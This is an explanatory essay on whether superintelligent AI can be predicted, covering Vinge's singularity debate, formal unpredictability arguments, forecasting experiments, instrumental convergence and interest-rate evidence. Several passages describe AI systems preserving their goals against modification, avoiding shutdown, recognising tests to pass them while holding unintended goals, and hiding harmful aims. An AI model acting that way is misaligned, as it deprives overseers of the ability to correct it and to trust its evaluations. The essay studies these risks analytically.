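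A superintelligence's goal may be the hardest thing to know. Engineers cannot be sure what goals training has given today's leading AI systems. Even if we knew the goal, we could predict only part of the outcome. Someone who correctly predicts that Kasparov will win a chess game still may not know how many pawns will be left on the board. If a superintelligence's goal had nothing to do with people, their fate might be as hard to predict from that goal as the number of pawns. Some steps, such as acquiring resources, may be easier to predict because they would help with almost any goal.

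Knowing a mind's goal may also not be enough to predict what it will choose in new circumstances. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that tries to help as many patients as possible. It has learned from experience exactly how often each of two treatments works. Doctors then start giving every patient a second drug that corrects blood pressure. Two accounts of how the body works fit everything the AI has observed, but they disagree about how the treatments will affect patients who previously had bad blood pressure, because nobody has seen those patients treated with their blood pressure corrected.

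| Patients | Treatment | Success rate, first account | Success rate, second account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the second drug | A | 40% | 40% |
| Without the second drug | B | 60% | 60% |
| With the second drug | A | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug | B | 80% | 40% |

An observer who has only watched the AI cannot tell which account it relies on, and so cannot say whether it will switch from B to A. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one choice, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. This AI is neither, because the observer cannot rule out A or B. They prove that choices tend to be easier to rule out when the new condition was already common in the agent's experience.

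The example shows a real limit on forecasting from goals, but the limit depends on the AI itself not knowing which treatment works. If the AI first ran a trial of the treatments with the second drug, it would find out. The observer could then predict that patients would get the better treatment, without knowing which one it was.

A smarter mind may also not be confined to rules we know. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but can be sure that it won't knock the board over. He then imagines a noughts-and-crosses machine that turns its own circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. Someone who plays noughts and crosses perfectly can still fail to foresee this, because every game takes place in a much more complicated world.

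People might see some strategies and still not recognise that they would work. People in the 11th century who were shown a sketch of an air conditioner would not see why it would cool a house, because they would not know the physics it depends on. They could not predict the result from the design, but if they knew what the machine was for and trusted whoever built it, they could still predict that the house would get cooler.

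Confidence that someone will succeed usually comes from their record. People expect Kasparov to win at chess because he has won so often, but a superintelligence would have no such record when it tried something for the first time. It might also fail in ways that its goal does not explain. For *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave AI models the same questions and programming tasks at least 30 times each, then separated consistent errors from those that varied between attempts. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of error that came from inconsistency. In one family of models, the larger versions were more consistent than the smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the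 steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Greater ability can also make a system easier to predict. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three subjects (kidney-disease screening, the hidden-role game Werewolf and the results of social-science experiments). They used some of the answers to calculate a single number for how strongly the model believed something, then used that number to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. This study tested short judgements, while Hägele and colleagues found the most inconsistency when models reasoned at length, so both results could hold for the same system.

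The reply shows that people cannot simply apply the chess forecast to a superintelligence. It does not establish that nothing can be predicted beyond superintelligence, which would be true only if people knew nothing useful about a superintelligence's goals, its abilities or the physical limits on what it could do.

### Yampolskiy's proof

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents Vinge's principle as a formal impossibility result. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, calls an intelligent system unpredictable if people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions it will take, even if they know its final goals. His proof, a few lines long, is the argument from copying with a superintelligence in place of the champion. A person who could accurately predict its decisions would be as smart as it is, which is impossible by the definition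 of superintelligence.

The proof therefore has the same limits. It assumes that anyone who can reproduce a system's decisions is equally intelligent, which is doubtful if they do it by working through the program for six years. It also rules out only predictions that are always exact. Yampolskiy accepts that people could make better-than-random statistical predictions and can usually foresee a system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps in between. His position is therefore much closer to the mild unpredictability claim than to "all bets are off".

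He also suggests, less convincingly, that as a rule of thumb a predictor's surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence. But Yudkowsky would make the same guesses about Kasparov and Mr. G, even though Kasparov is further above him. Smolin and Wilder also found that the more capable models answered more predictably.

Yampolskiy also concludes that because AI is unpredictable, it can never be completely safe, though people can still make it safer. This does not follow from the proof, because people can guarantee that a system will stay within certain limits without predicting exactly what it will do. For example, programmers can guarantee that a chess program will make only legal moves without knowing which ones it will choose. Guaranteeing the safety of a superintelligence that acts in the wider world would be far harder, because people would have to rule out dangerous strategies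 that they might not recognise.

### Limits that apply to simple systems

Yampolskiy also cites two ideas from the theory of computation, but neither depends on intelligence. Rice's theorem shows that no single method can decide, for every program, whether the program will behave in a certain way, such as producing a particular output. People can still prove such things about many individual programs.

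The other idea is computational irreducibility, described by the physicist Stephen Wolfram. Some programs have no shortcut, so the only way to find out what they will do after a million steps is to run them for a million steps. Even some very simple programs are like this, such as a row of black and white cells that change colour according to the colours of their neighbours. Yampolskiy reports that the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld ignored the fine detail of such systems and found that the large-scale behaviour could be predictable even when the individual cells were not.

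Chaos also limits prediction, because in a chaotic system tiny differences at the start grow until they change the outcome. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, AI Impacts calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. Twelve bounces multiply the uncertainty by about 240 million, so an uncertainty the width of an atom grows to the width of a disk. Measuring the starting position five times as precisely would extend the forecast by only one bounce, and nobody can measure it more finely than the width of an atom.

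Chaos limits what a superintelligence could foresee as well as what people could foresee about it. But an agent that can act does not have to predict everything in advance. A skilled player keeps the ball in play by responding to each bounce as it comes. A capable agent that wants a steady result could make the outcome more predictable than it would be otherwise.

### What experiments have found

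Researchers have begun to measure how well people and AI systems can predict AI, and statistical models have done better than people. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports a test by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini in which people predicted GPT-4's performance only slightly better than chance. It also cites a finding that people's predictions become less reliable as AI systems improve.

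Vinge's principle does not explain Carlini's result, because GPT-4 was not smarter overall than the people guessing. Yudkowsky points out that a system can be less capable than people and still surprise them if it searches among options that they find hard to think about.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, is a better test because it plays far better than any human. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched its internal workings for ideas absent from human games and found positions that illustrated them. Four grandmasters chose a move in each position, which counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The grandmasters then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those positions and tried new positions based on the same ideas.

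| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each percentage covers only 12 to 16 positions, so the fourth grandmaster's improvement is one extra correct answer. The new positions may also have been easier. Still, Schut and colleagues picked the positions for their unfamiliar ideas, and some of the best players in the world matched AlphaZero in about a quarter of them without help and in nearly half after a little study. In the second round, the grandmasters also often mentioned AlphaZero's move before choosing another, so they understood more than their scores show.

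Asking an AI system to explain itself has helped less. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of its behaviour helped five other models, some weak and some strong, predict what it would do if the prompt changed. Ordinary explanations made no difference. After researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

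AI models have one advantage over people in forecasting AI. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that models predict their own behaviour better than other models do, and that they also predict similar models well. The best forecaster of a new system might therefore be its immediate predecessor, unless the new system is so much more capable that their similarity no longer helps.

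A model's overall performance is much easier to predict than its individual answers. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) used the test scores of older models to predict those of eight models released in early 2025. Given one score from each new model, the typical error on its other tests was between 10 and 25%. With ten scores, the error fell to between 1 and 5%. Without using test scores, *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) predicted how often each of 100 models would succeed at simulated household tasks, based on the probabilities that model assigned to actions recorded from two other models. Both methods require access to the new model, so they can't predict its performance before it exists.

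Forecasts can be useful without being accurate. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) studied models in a game where the opponent has two options. A player who gives one option a 51% chance should respond the same way as one who gives it 99%, so a model can play well with poor estimates. People facing a superintelligence might likewise need to know only which of two outcomes is more likely.

Developers already try to forecast how a new model will behave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes giving the new model the openings of recent conversations between users and earlier models, and counting how often it misbehaves. The method works best with the developer's own private data. But the conversations come from people using older models, so they may not prompt the new model to use abilities that the older ones lacked. The method can therefore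 miss rare, serious failures that those abilities make possible.

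## What could still be known about a world with superintelligence

Vinge thought that people could not understand a world run by superhuman minds, a larger claim than that nobody can predict such a mind's next move. He liked to compare people after the Singularity to a goldfish in today's world. More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* reprints a passage in which Vinge imagines bringing Mark Twain forward to 1997 in a time machine. Vinge thought someone could explain the modern world to Twain in a day or two, and that Twain would love it. A goldfish would stay "permanently clueless", however long anyone spent explaining.

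Twain could not have foreseen most of 1997 either, but unlike the goldfish, he could have followed an explanation of it. The analogy is therefore about comprehension and does not show how much people could predict.

### Wall or fog

In the 1998 debate he organised, Hanson objected that the analogy puts all creatures on a single scale of intelligence and assumes that none can understand another far above it. He thought the important difference was whether a mind can handle abstract ideas. Goldfish don't understand people because they don't seem to understand anything abstract. People can understand abstract ideas, and Hanson argued that even a very stupid computer program can take in almost anything if someone explains it in enough detail. Understanding superhuman minds might require new concepts, but he saw little reason to think that people couldn't learn them, since researchers had learned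 a great deal about quantum computers after only a few years of serious thought. Groups of people also manage systems that no single member understands.

This is a good reply to the claim that people could never understand such minds, but it doesn't account for how long understanding takes. If superhuman minds rebuilt their world every week, people might not understand each version until long after it was gone.

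Hanson thought our view of the future "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", with no "opaque wall" across it. He had argued on the Extropians list that July that knowledge does not come labelled with the years it applies to. For example, people who understand banking already know things that would help them forecast banking after the Singularity. People in 1998 knew more about 2098 than people in 1898 had, and he expected them to know still more by 2008, so there was no date beyond which they knew nothing.

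Dan Clemmensen, another member of the list, replied that the only relevant thing people had learned since 1898 was that a singularity was likely. He guessed that banking would be irrelevant if there were only one superintelligence. He also said that people should not trust human insight too far, since it had produced communism and Freudian psychology. He was right that knowledge about banking is useless if banks disappear, but his argument that a single superintelligence would have no use for banks is itself quite sensible reasoning about the world after the Singularity.

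The programmer Hal Finney accepted the comparison of people trying to understand posthumans with insects trying to understand people, but he thought people might still be able to draw some simple, correct conclusions about posthumans without appreciating their thoughts. Insects probably don't understand anything, he wrote, so it means little to say that they don't understand people. He thought a fairer test was whether the simple model of the world built into an insect's instincts works as well on people as on everything else. Butterflies avoid large animals, which is a good policy with people because some of those who approach a butterfly want to catch it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived successfully alongside people for a very long time.

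Insects evolved these instincts over many generations, as those with the wrong instincts died. People would have no such chance to learn from repeated failure. Also, a butterfly's instincts protect it from a child with a net but not from a farmer who ploughs up the meadow, and the farmer is the greater danger. Finney's argument shows that some knowledge is possible, but people might still lack the knowledge that mattered most to them.

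### What Vinge conceded

Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a human-level mind could understand higher ones in a general way. His intuition still favoured the strong claim. But over the previous five or ten years he had found a "more level-headed view of superhumanity" increasingly plausible, and he defended the mild claim as "still very credible".

He gave an example of a superhuman that people could imagine fairly easily. Self-awareness is probably a small part of what goes on in a human mind. A superhuman might have a conscious part no deeper than a person's, supported by a far larger and more capable unconscious. It would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. People could talk to it and understand its decisions, though perhaps not how it had reached them.

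Hanson replied on 7 September that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". He found it hard to object to "qualitatively less understandable", so he turned to timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that if our descendants kept improving their technology for a billion years, we might find their world very hard to picture. Vinge thought a change of that size would probably take only a few years once superhuman machines existed, and Hanson wanted an analysis that supported this.

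Hanson did not get one. On 16 September, after Vinge had restated his two basic points, he gave up and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

Yudkowsky had already complained that Hanson was examining Vinge's idea instead of asking what would happen on Earth. The criticism is fair, because a claim can be true even if its best-known supporter defends it badly. Still, the exchange left the strong claim with little support beyond an analogy and an intuition.

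In a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), Vinge repeated his goldfish comparison and said he was more convinced than most people that nobody could see past the event horizon. But he added that the point might be moot if people became smarter on the way. The roboticist Hans Moravec had told him in 1982 that the change would seem smooth to anyone taking part, and said "I intend to ride that curve". Vinge had given one answer to this in the 1998 debate. An embryo grows into a child, he wrote, but the change is so large that it seems wrong to describe it as the embryo's horizon moving further away. A person who rode Moravec's curve might likewise not remain the same person.

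### Physical limits

People who reject the strong claim need to say what they can predict and why. The laws of physics are the safest basis for a forecast. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford expected that superhuman minds still could not travel faster than light. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, so nothing a superintelligence did on Earth could affect it for at least four years.

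Bostrom predicted much more in his 1998 comments. He thought a superintelligence would start a wave of colonisation that spread through space in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light. Physics sets the maximum speed of such a wave, but whether there would be one depends on whether the superintelligence would want distant matter and energy.

The apparent absence of aliens is a weak test of this forecast. If advanced civilisations usually expanded at such speeds, any that arose near us long ago should have arrived by now, so either none arose or they did not expand. Vinge had suggested that such civilisations might be too strange for us to interact with, but Bostrom rejected this. In 1998 Vinge thought their apparent absence was easier to explain if intelligent species tend to destroy themselves.

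Forecasts from physics could fail if the physics is wrong, and Vinge warned that some barriers we regard as immovable may be misconceptions. However, new theories usually keep the successful predictions of old ones. Relativity replaced Newton's theory of gravity, but engineers still use Newton's equations to design bridges. Vinge once suggested that a posthuman world might be able to achieve any goal that people could state and objectively measure, but in 1998 he conceded that the physicist Michael Nielsen had found good examples of clear goals that would remain out of reach.

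The greater weakness is that physical limits exclude few possible futures. The speed-of-light limit, for example, permits both a galaxy full of happy people and a galaxy full of paperclips. Bostrom's definition of Unpredictability also made an exception for whatever follows directly from physics, so someone could accept all these limits and still believe that nothing else about the future is predictable.

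### Competition

Bostrom also expected that if several independent superintelligences competed, economic reasoning would make some of their behaviour predictable. Such a forecast does not require knowing each competitor's goals. Suppose two groups of machines start with equal resources. One group reinvests everything and doubles its resources every year, while the other spends more on other things and doubles its resources every two years. The faster group has 32 times as much as the other after ten years, and about a thousand times as much after twenty. It would then own almost everything, even if it included only half the machines at the start.

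A paper by Hanson derived mathematical predictions about posthuman behaviour. Clemmensen thought it was well reasoned but found two unsupported assumptions, that a superintelligence would want to expand and that there would be more than one. He imagined a superintelligence that checked Hanson's argument and agreed that the conclusions followed from the assumptions, but worked out by examining itself that all superintelligences would prefer to merge.

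The example of the two groups partly answers Clemmensen's doubt about expansion, because only some of the machines need to want to expand. This answer does not apply if there is only one superintelligence, which Bostrom thought quite possible. The forecast could also fail if the competitors agreed to limit their growth. People find such agreements hard to enforce, but machines might find it easier if they could inspect one another's goals.

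In a short 1996 essay, Vinge described a less hostile kind of competition. Even very different types of bacteria exchange genes, so a solution that loses in one place survives elsewhere and may be useful again. When a company fails, its staff take what they know to other companies. Vinge imagined a network of billions of minds that competed this way, joining for large problems and splitting up for small ones. It would be hard to say who the competitors were in such a world, but one could still expect useful knowledge to spread.

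### The values of the first superintelligence

If a single superintelligence came to dominate, forecasters would need to know its values. Bostrom's "track hypothesis" was an attempt to predict them. He reasoned that people will create the first superintelligence, or may even become it, so they should be able to influence its values. Its technology would then let it make the world match those values. A forecaster could therefore list the values that the most influential people are likely to hold when it is created. Each set of values would have an "attractor", Bostrom's term for the state of the world that contains as much as possible of what those people value. History would settle onto one of a small number of tracks, each leading to its own attractor.

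The hypothesis is unusually ambitious because it would let people describe the far future by studying those who build the machine. It also assumes that the builders get what they intended. In 1998 Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would end up with unintended values only if someone made a serious mistake. He thought a superintelligence with the goal of turning the universe into park benches was possible, but found it hard to imagine why anybody would build it.

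He later saw more reason to worry about this. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on an island, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. It also proposes the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. If the thesis is true, a forecaster can infer almost nothing about which track the world is on from the fact that a machine is superintelligent.

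Bostrom still thought prediction was possible. People can expect the machine to pursue the goal its designers gave it, if those designers are competent. A digital copy of a person's brain may inherit that person's motives, although copying or later improvements could corrupt them. Some behaviour may be predictable even if nobody knows the machine's goal, because it would be useful for almost any goal.

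### Describing a world and understanding it

Even a forecaster who knew the winning value might not know what the world would look like. Nobody knows, for example, how to arrange matter to produce the most pleasure. Bostrom noted that even if someone worked this out, people still could not imagine how such intense pleasure would feel. He accepted that posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us in this sense as we are to goldfish, but thought we could still usefully predict much of their behaviour.

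We already know some animals in this way. We know that bats find their way by listening for echoes, so we can predict that a bat will avoid a wall in complete darkness, even though we don't know what it is like to perceive a wall by its echo. Twain is the opposite case, since he could have understood life in 1997 but not predicted it.

According to another participant in the 1998 discussions, much of Vinge's concern was about being unable to imagine any possibilities at all, which is different from being unable to predict the future correctly. The participant pointed out that people in 1798 could not predict 1898, and people in 1898 could not predict 1998. Science-fiction writers are also often wrong about the future, and it does them no harm.

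A person can understand a description of Vinge's world of merging minds, and work out some of what follows from it, without knowing how merging feels. Suppose two minds merge on Tuesday and separate on Friday. If one of them made a promise on Monday, it is unclear who should keep it on Wednesday. A correct description is enough for most practical purposes, such as knowing whether people will be alive and have enough to eat, but not for deciding whether to become such a mind.

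### Means that suit almost any goal

The most influential attempt to predict a superintelligence's behavior without knowing its goals is the instrumental convergence thesis. Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all self-improving systems would protect their goals from modification and themselves from harm, and would try to acquire resources and use them efficiently. Bostrom (2012) stated the general thesis that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things because, in a wide range of situations, those things make an agent more likely to succeed whatever its final goal is.

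For example, an agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own life. It also has a reason to keep its present goal, because if the goal changed, it would stop working towards the old one. Bostrom thought that for software, which can copy itself, keeping the goal might matter more than preserving any particular copy.

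If this is right, greater intelligence makes an agent's choice of means easier to predict. A more intelligent agent is more likely to notice which means would help it, so it should pursue them more reliably. Vinge's goldfish argument suggests the reverse, that people can predict less as the gap in intelligence grows.

Philosophers have challenged both the general thesis and its details. Bostrom himself listed exceptions to goal preservation. For example, an agent might adopt a final goal of keeping its promises so that others would trust it. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects goal preservation altogether. Instrumental rationality requires taking the necessary means to one's current goals. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and their co-author argue that an agent can abandon a goal without violating this requirement, since it then no longer has that goal. They may be right about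 what rationality requires, but an agent that judges every option by its present goal, as in standard decision theory, would still reject most changes to that goal because it chooses before the change.

The mathematical evidence is also weaker than it first seems. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues published a proof that agents with most goals would keep their options open, and most later proofs build on their model. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room, where it can settle permanently in either of two states. It cares only about where it ends up. If we know nothing about its preferences and treat each of the three end states as equally likely to be its favourite, it will avoid shutdown two times out of three. If the room has 99 states, it will avoid shutdown 99 times out of 100. Turner and colleagues proved a more general result by taking any set of rewards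 and counting how many ways of swapping them between states lead the agent to keep its options open.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows what is wrong with this kind of counting. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 98 states and the room has two, the same reasoning implies that 98 out of 100 agents will choose Dreamland, so engineers could make dangerous agents safe just by telling them about it. One could reply that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but this gives up the assumption that each state is equally likely to be the favourite, which the argument that agents would avoid shutdown also needs. The objection defeats the proof as evidence about real agents, though it does not show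 that they would let people shut them down.

Thorstad also distinguishes between what would help an agent and what the agent would do. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Predicting a catastrophe would require showing that many agents would want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. He argues that neither the proofs nor the informal arguments establish this.

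In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends a more limited version of the thesis. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of results it can bring about, including results that involve chance. By this measure, an agent usually has more power if it survives, because it could normally do nothing and get whatever would have followed its death. Free information never reduces its power, because it can ignore the information. Survival and free information are therefore useful for nearly any goal.

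But Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. His proof uses a choice between two options, shown here with ten possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table gives the chance that each agent gets an outcome it likes.

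| Option | Agent that likes nine of the ten outcomes | Agent that likes only one |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 100% | 11% |
| Make one outcome three times as likely | 92% | 25% |

An agent that is easy to please should rule out the one outcome it dislikes, while an agent that is hard to please should make its favourite outcome more likely. Both options give the agent a kind of power, but we can't predict which it will prefer without knowing something about its goals.

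This problem mostly disappears if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome it chose. Tarsney concludes that most agents who maximise expected value would be tempted to seek such power, unless their prospects were already very good or seeking it required very large sacrifices. He thinks we may learn relatively little from the thesis about a world with many powerful agents, where none can hope for that much power.

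Forecasts based on competition apply only in the opposite case, when there are many rivals. One can therefore expect heavy use of matter and energy whether there is one superintelligence or many. A single agent would gather resources for its goal, and among many agents, those that gathered resources would outgrow the others. This is probably the best-supported forecast that goes beyond physics, but it could be wrong if a dominant superintelligence wanted to leave most things alone.

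### Finding out what a model wants

What happens to people is harder to predict than the use of resources, because it depends much more on the superintelligence's goals. Its developers should be in the best position to know those goals, but today's developers have not solved the simpler problem of identifying the goals of current AI systems.

Good behaviour in training may not reveal which goals a system has learned. Thorstad describes a program that researchers trained to open chests with keys. When they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Pursuing either goal, collecting keys or opening chests, had led to success in training, so that success could not show which one the program had learned.

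Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems grow more capable and learn from more varied situations. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. It answered no, because its aim would be to save lives and end suffering. This answer shows that the model could infer what people would want despite a badly worded instruction. It is much weaker evidence about what a system with real power would do, since a system can identify what people value without sharing those values. Thorstad acknowledges that even current systems are hard to interpret, and that a system with harmful goals might have a reason to hide them.

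Developers can also test how a model behaves, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. If a new model breaks the rules in far fewer tests than its predecessor, it could be much better behaved, better at recognising tests, or some of both.

A good test score cannot rule out that a model has goals its developers did not intend. A model with the intended goals would pass the tests, but so might one with other goals if it could infer that failing would lead the developers to retrain it. The instrumental convergence thesis predicts this behaviour from a capable agent that tries to preserve its goals.

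Unlike a goldfish trying to understand humans, developers understand what a goal is and can describe many dangerous ones, but they have no reliable way to find out which goals a model has. A better way to identify a model's goals from its internal workings would make its behaviour easier to predict, even if the model were much more intelligent than the people using it.

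## Saving, investing and planning when the outcome is unknown

Developers must decide whether to release a model even when they cannot tell what goals it has, and everyone else must still decide how much to save. If the strong unpredictability claim were true, nobody could choose an action for its effects on the world after superintelligence. Bostrom objected in 1998 that anyone convinced of the claim would have no reason to try to make the Singularity turn out well, because they could not tell what their actions would lead to. He and Hanson both complained that the claim had become a mental block against thinking about what might come next.

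Bostrom's objection shows that a person cannot consistently hold that nothing can be predicted beyond superintelligence and also urge others to hurry towards it, or to make it safe, for the sake of the world that follows. The claim may still be true, since a true claim can have unwelcome consequences.

### Starting an avalanche

Vinge thought people could still influence the result. In his 1993 essay, he wrote that small things trigger even the largest avalanche, and that "we have the freedom to establish initial conditions" that lead to a less harmful outcome. He admitted that the right nudge might not be clear.

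Vinge's reply works only if people know something about where different starting conditions lead, which the strong claim rules out. Ski patrols, for example, start avalanches on purpose before too much snow builds up. They cannot predict where each block of snow will stop, but they know that snow slides downhill, so they first clear people from the slope below. Without that knowledge, they would have no reason to prefer one starting point to another.

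Philosophers call a similar problem cluelessness. James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that even trivial acts have enormous effects that nobody can foresee. Delaying a stranger for a minute may change when they conceive a child, and therefore which child they have and who that child's descendants are. If an act is right only when its total consequences are best, it seems nobody ever knows which acts are right.

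Hilary Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that many such cases are harmless. We have no more reason to think that delaying the stranger will produce a tyrant than that it will prevent one, so the two possibilities cancel out and we can decide based on the foreseeable effects. Cases are difficult when there are real reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. For example, publishing a better method of controlling AI might prevent an accident, but it might also encourage companies to release more powerful systems sooner.

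Under the strong claim, every decision about superintelligence resembles the case of the delayed stranger. If people know nothing about what an action will do after superintelligence arrives, those effects give them no reason for or against it, and they should judge the action by what it will do before then. A government could still ban a dangerous product because of the harm it would cause next year. The difficult cases arise under the mild claim, because people know enough to have conflicting reasons. They can look for more evidence before acting and prefer steps they can reverse.

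### A saver's calculation

Suppose someone is deciding whether to save money for thirty years and thinks there is a 30% chance that it will be worthless by then. To make up for this risk, the savings must pay about 1.43 times as much (1/0.7) in the other 70% of cases. If $100 would otherwise have had to grow to $200 to make saving worthwhile, it must now grow to $286. That takes an extra return of about 1.2 percentage points a year.

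But the event that worries the saver might also raise returns. For savings that would pay $100 if nothing unusual happened, the table compares three possible outcomes in the remaining 30% of cases. It assumes that a person with ten times the income values an extra dollar a tenth as much.

| What happens in the 30% of cases | Savings pay | Value of each dollar to the saver | Expected value of saving |
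|---|---|---|---|
| Money becomes worthless | $100 | None | 70 |
| Savings and the saver's income both grow tenfold | $1,000 | One tenth of normal | 100 |
| Savings grow tenfold, but the saver loses a job and income halves | $1,000 | Twice normal | 670 |

Saving loses value in the first case, is unaffected in the second and becomes nearly seven times as valuable in the third. The claim that "all bets are off" is no help in predicting which case to expect, so it gives no reason to save more or less. It is also no help in choosing what to own, since shares in a company that owns the machines might rise tenfold while cash in a bank account does not.

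In the 70% of cases in which nothing unusual happens, a person who has spent everything faces old age without savings. That is a worse outcome than having saved unnecessarily and missed some earlier spending. Giving up on a pension therefore makes sense only for someone who is quite confident that money will lose its value.

### What interest rates should reveal

If many people changed how much they saved because they expected superintelligence, interest rates should move. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposed using this to test what investors believe. AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can, and the EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that market prices reflect the available information.

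The test uses the Ramsey rule, a standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures impatience and g is the expected growth rate of consumption. The number σ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With σ = 1, someone who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much, as in the saver's table.

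Suppose ρ is 1% and people expect to consume 2% more next year. A dollar next year will matter slightly less to them than a dollar today, so they will lend only if they get back about 3% more than they lent. If they expect to consume 30% more, they will want about 31%. Few people would cut back today to have more money next year, when they expect to be much richer anyway, and many would want to borrow.

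Expected extinction also raises the interest rate, because a lender gets no benefit from a loan that falls due after everyone has died. An annual risk of extinction, h, adds to impatience, ρ, so r = ρ + h + σg. With 2% growth, a 2% risk each year would raise the rate from 3% to 5%.

The test therefore doesn't require anyone to know whether superintelligence would be good or bad for people. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) notes that the effect should reach even assets with no direct connection to AI, such as US Treasury bonds. Chow and colleagues found that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. If markets were wrong, people could profit by betting that rates would rise, and philanthropists could borrow cheaply to do good immediately.

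*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the academic version of the argument, adds evidence from many countries that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real interest rates, which supports the part of the argument about growth. Nobody has comparable evidence about extinction, because investors have never faced a widely accepted forecast of it.

### Objections to the test

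People who expect doomsday may not borrow as the theory assumes. If they borrow heavily to enjoy their last years and doomsday doesn't come, they have to repay the money. Banks also rarely make large loans lasting decades to people who plan to spend the money on holidays.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) presents a different objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". Having more of the goods people already buy would make an extra dollar less valuable, but growth also creates new goods. If AI made it possible to buy another fifty years of healthy life, people might save all they could for it, and interest rates could fall. Workers who expected to lose their jobs to machines would also have a reason to save more, even if average consumption was about to rise sharply.

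However, saving for this reason need not lower interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models an economy in which automation moves income from workers to whoever controls the AI systems, and each household's share of that control depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households therefore compete to accumulate wealth beforehand, and they accept a lower return on productive capital because owning it will also bring them a larger share of AI labour. Under the main assumptions, the one-year interest rate rises to 10–16% even before any breakthrough, compared with about 3% without this competition.

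The example of 31% interest also assumes that people are certain the boom will happen. Lenders might instead give it a 30% chance. Thirty years of 30% growth would make people more than 2,000 times as rich, so a dollar repaid at the end would be worth almost nothing to them. A thirty-year lender, like the saver, would therefore need to receive 1.43 times as much if the boom doesn't happen, which adds 1.2 percentage points to the annual interest rate. A 30% chance of extinction would have the same effect. The table applies this reasoning to other probabilities.

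| Chance that a dollar is worth almost nothing in thirty years | Rise in the thirty-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 percentage points |
| 30% | 1.2 percentage points |
| 50% | 2.3 percentage points |
| 90% | 7.7 percentage points |

Low long-term interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't consider a transformation nearly certain, but weak evidence that they consider it unlikely. A change of one or two percentage points could easily have other causes, such as government borrowing or an ageing population.

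### What markets have shown

Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid a real return of about 1.5% a year in January 2023, when Chow and colleagues published their argument, and about 2.5% for most of 2025. If AI had caused the whole increase, it would correspond to about a 26% chance that a dollar will be worth almost nothing in thirty years. Neither return is close to what we would see if investors were confident of explosive growth.

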